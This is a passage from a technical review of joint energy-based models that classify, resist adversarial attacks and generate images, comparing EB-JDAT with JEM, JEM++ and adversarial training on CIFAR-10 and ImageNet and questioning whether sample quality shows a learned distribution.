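Some recent models are designed to classify, resist attacks and generate images with a single set of weights. Jiang and colleagues first compared the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. They found that clean and attacked images had almost the same energies in adversarially trained networks, while clean and generated images were closer in energy in JEMs. The researchers therefore set out to align the energies of all three kinds of image.

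The first of these findings is less informative than it looks. The energy of an image with its correct label is minus the score for that label, and attackers usually succeed by lowering that score relative to the others. A robust network will therefore tend to have a small energy gap between clean and attacked images whether or not it models the data.

Their method, EB-JDAT, adds three gradients at each update:

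- the cross-entropy on attacked images, as in adversarial training;
- a term that narrows the energy gap between each clean image and an altered copy, after five steps have pushed the copy's energy up;
- the log p(x) term from JEM, with samples drawn by Langevin dynamics.

On CIFAR-10 they report:

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
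| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| JEAT, the method of Zhu and colleagues | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| WEAT, with its own starting images | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 |
| EB-JDAT | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The paper's introduction gives EB-JDAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 68.76%, but its results table lists that figure under PGD, a weaker attack. AutoAttack is a better test of EB-JDAT than of purifiers, because EB-JDAT classifies an image in one ordinary pass through the network. But Jiang and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defence, so one designed around the model's energies might lower its robust accuracy.

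On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT was slightly less accurate on clean images than adversarial training with the same architecture on a million diffusion-generated images (90.39% against 91.12%), but more robust (66.30% against 63.35%). On CIFAR-100, their robust accuracy was practically equal, at 35.63% and 35.65%. Jiang and colleagues estimate that EB-JDAT took 67 hours on one graphics card, compared with over 1,400 for the adversarial training. Larger networks trained on generated images had already passed 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2023, so joint training is not the most robust method, though it may take less computing time.

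An experiment that removed parts of the method is more revealing about the source of the robustness. It used a version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++:

| Training terms | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Plus the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| Plus log p(x) | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Most of the robustness comes from training on attacked images. The energy gap adds less than two points, but it also prevents the collapse that ended the first run after 41 passes through the data. The log p(x) term, the only one that uses sampling to train the network to model natural images, slightly improves accuracy and image quality but doesn't change robustness.

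*JEM++* (2021) is better evidence that modelling images can help. It made JEM's training faster and more stable, and its robust accuracy in the first table is 41.06% without adversarial training. But its FID is almost the same as JEM's, so better images cannot explain the difference of nearly 37 points in robust accuracy. Another joint model in the same comparison had a much better FID of 17.38 but a robust accuracy of only 29.63%.

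None of these models is a good generator by current standards. On CIFAR-10, the StyleGAN2 and diffusion models that Gowal and colleagues used have FIDs about a tenth of EB-JDAT's. Different code can give very different FIDs for the same model. Grathwohl and colleagues, for example, measured 107 for a model that an earlier paper had reported at 48.9. But such differences are unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold gap.

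ImageNet has been harder for joint models. Jiang and colleagues used only 100 of its classes at 64 by 64 pixels, where EB-JDAT reached 63.02% accuracy, and 32.40% under AutoAttack. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a joint model on larger, 256-pixel ImageNet images. They claim that it matches VAR-d16, an autoregressive model, and beats two strong diffusion models, ADM-G and LDM-4-G, while remaining adversarially robust. If other groups confirm this, joint models can match some dedicated generators, though not necessarily the newest.

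Another approach is to avoid modelling pixels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes JEMs for ImageNet that work on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder, with a setting that shifts the balance between classification and generation. Using these codes makes the computation feasible, but it also means that much of the detail in the finished pictures comes from the autoencoder's decoder, which is not trained as part of the joint model.

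### Whether good samples show a learned distribution

Yin and colleagues motivate their work with the idea that a model's image quality reflects how well it captures the data distribution. This is reasonable for a sampler that starts from pure noise and runs until its starting point no longer affects the images, but few of the samplers described above work this way.

Generating an image with a short chain of gradient steps requires good gradients only along the path those steps take. The gradients can be accurate there even when the model is badly wrong about how probable one kind of image is compared with another. GANs are the extreme case, because they produce excellent samples but provide no usable density.

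When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked JEM's samples by p(x), the top 100 were all cars, though CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class. Within a class, the most probable samples had a centred object on a white background. During training, samples were almost always frogs after few sampling steps and almost always cars after many.

JEM's densities are also a weak guide to whether an image comes from outside the training data. When p(x) was used to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, it scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Glow, a normalising flow, scored only 0.05 because it gave house numbers higher densities than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. But an ordinary Wide ResNet scored 0.93 using only its confidence in its chosen label.

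There is even less reason to think that networks trained only for robustness model the data, since a few distinguishing features can be enough for their task. Santurkar and colleagues trained one such network on horses and zebras with L∞ perturbations. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so following its gradients did not turn zebras into horses. Even the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues measured accepted a far wider range of images than occurs naturally.
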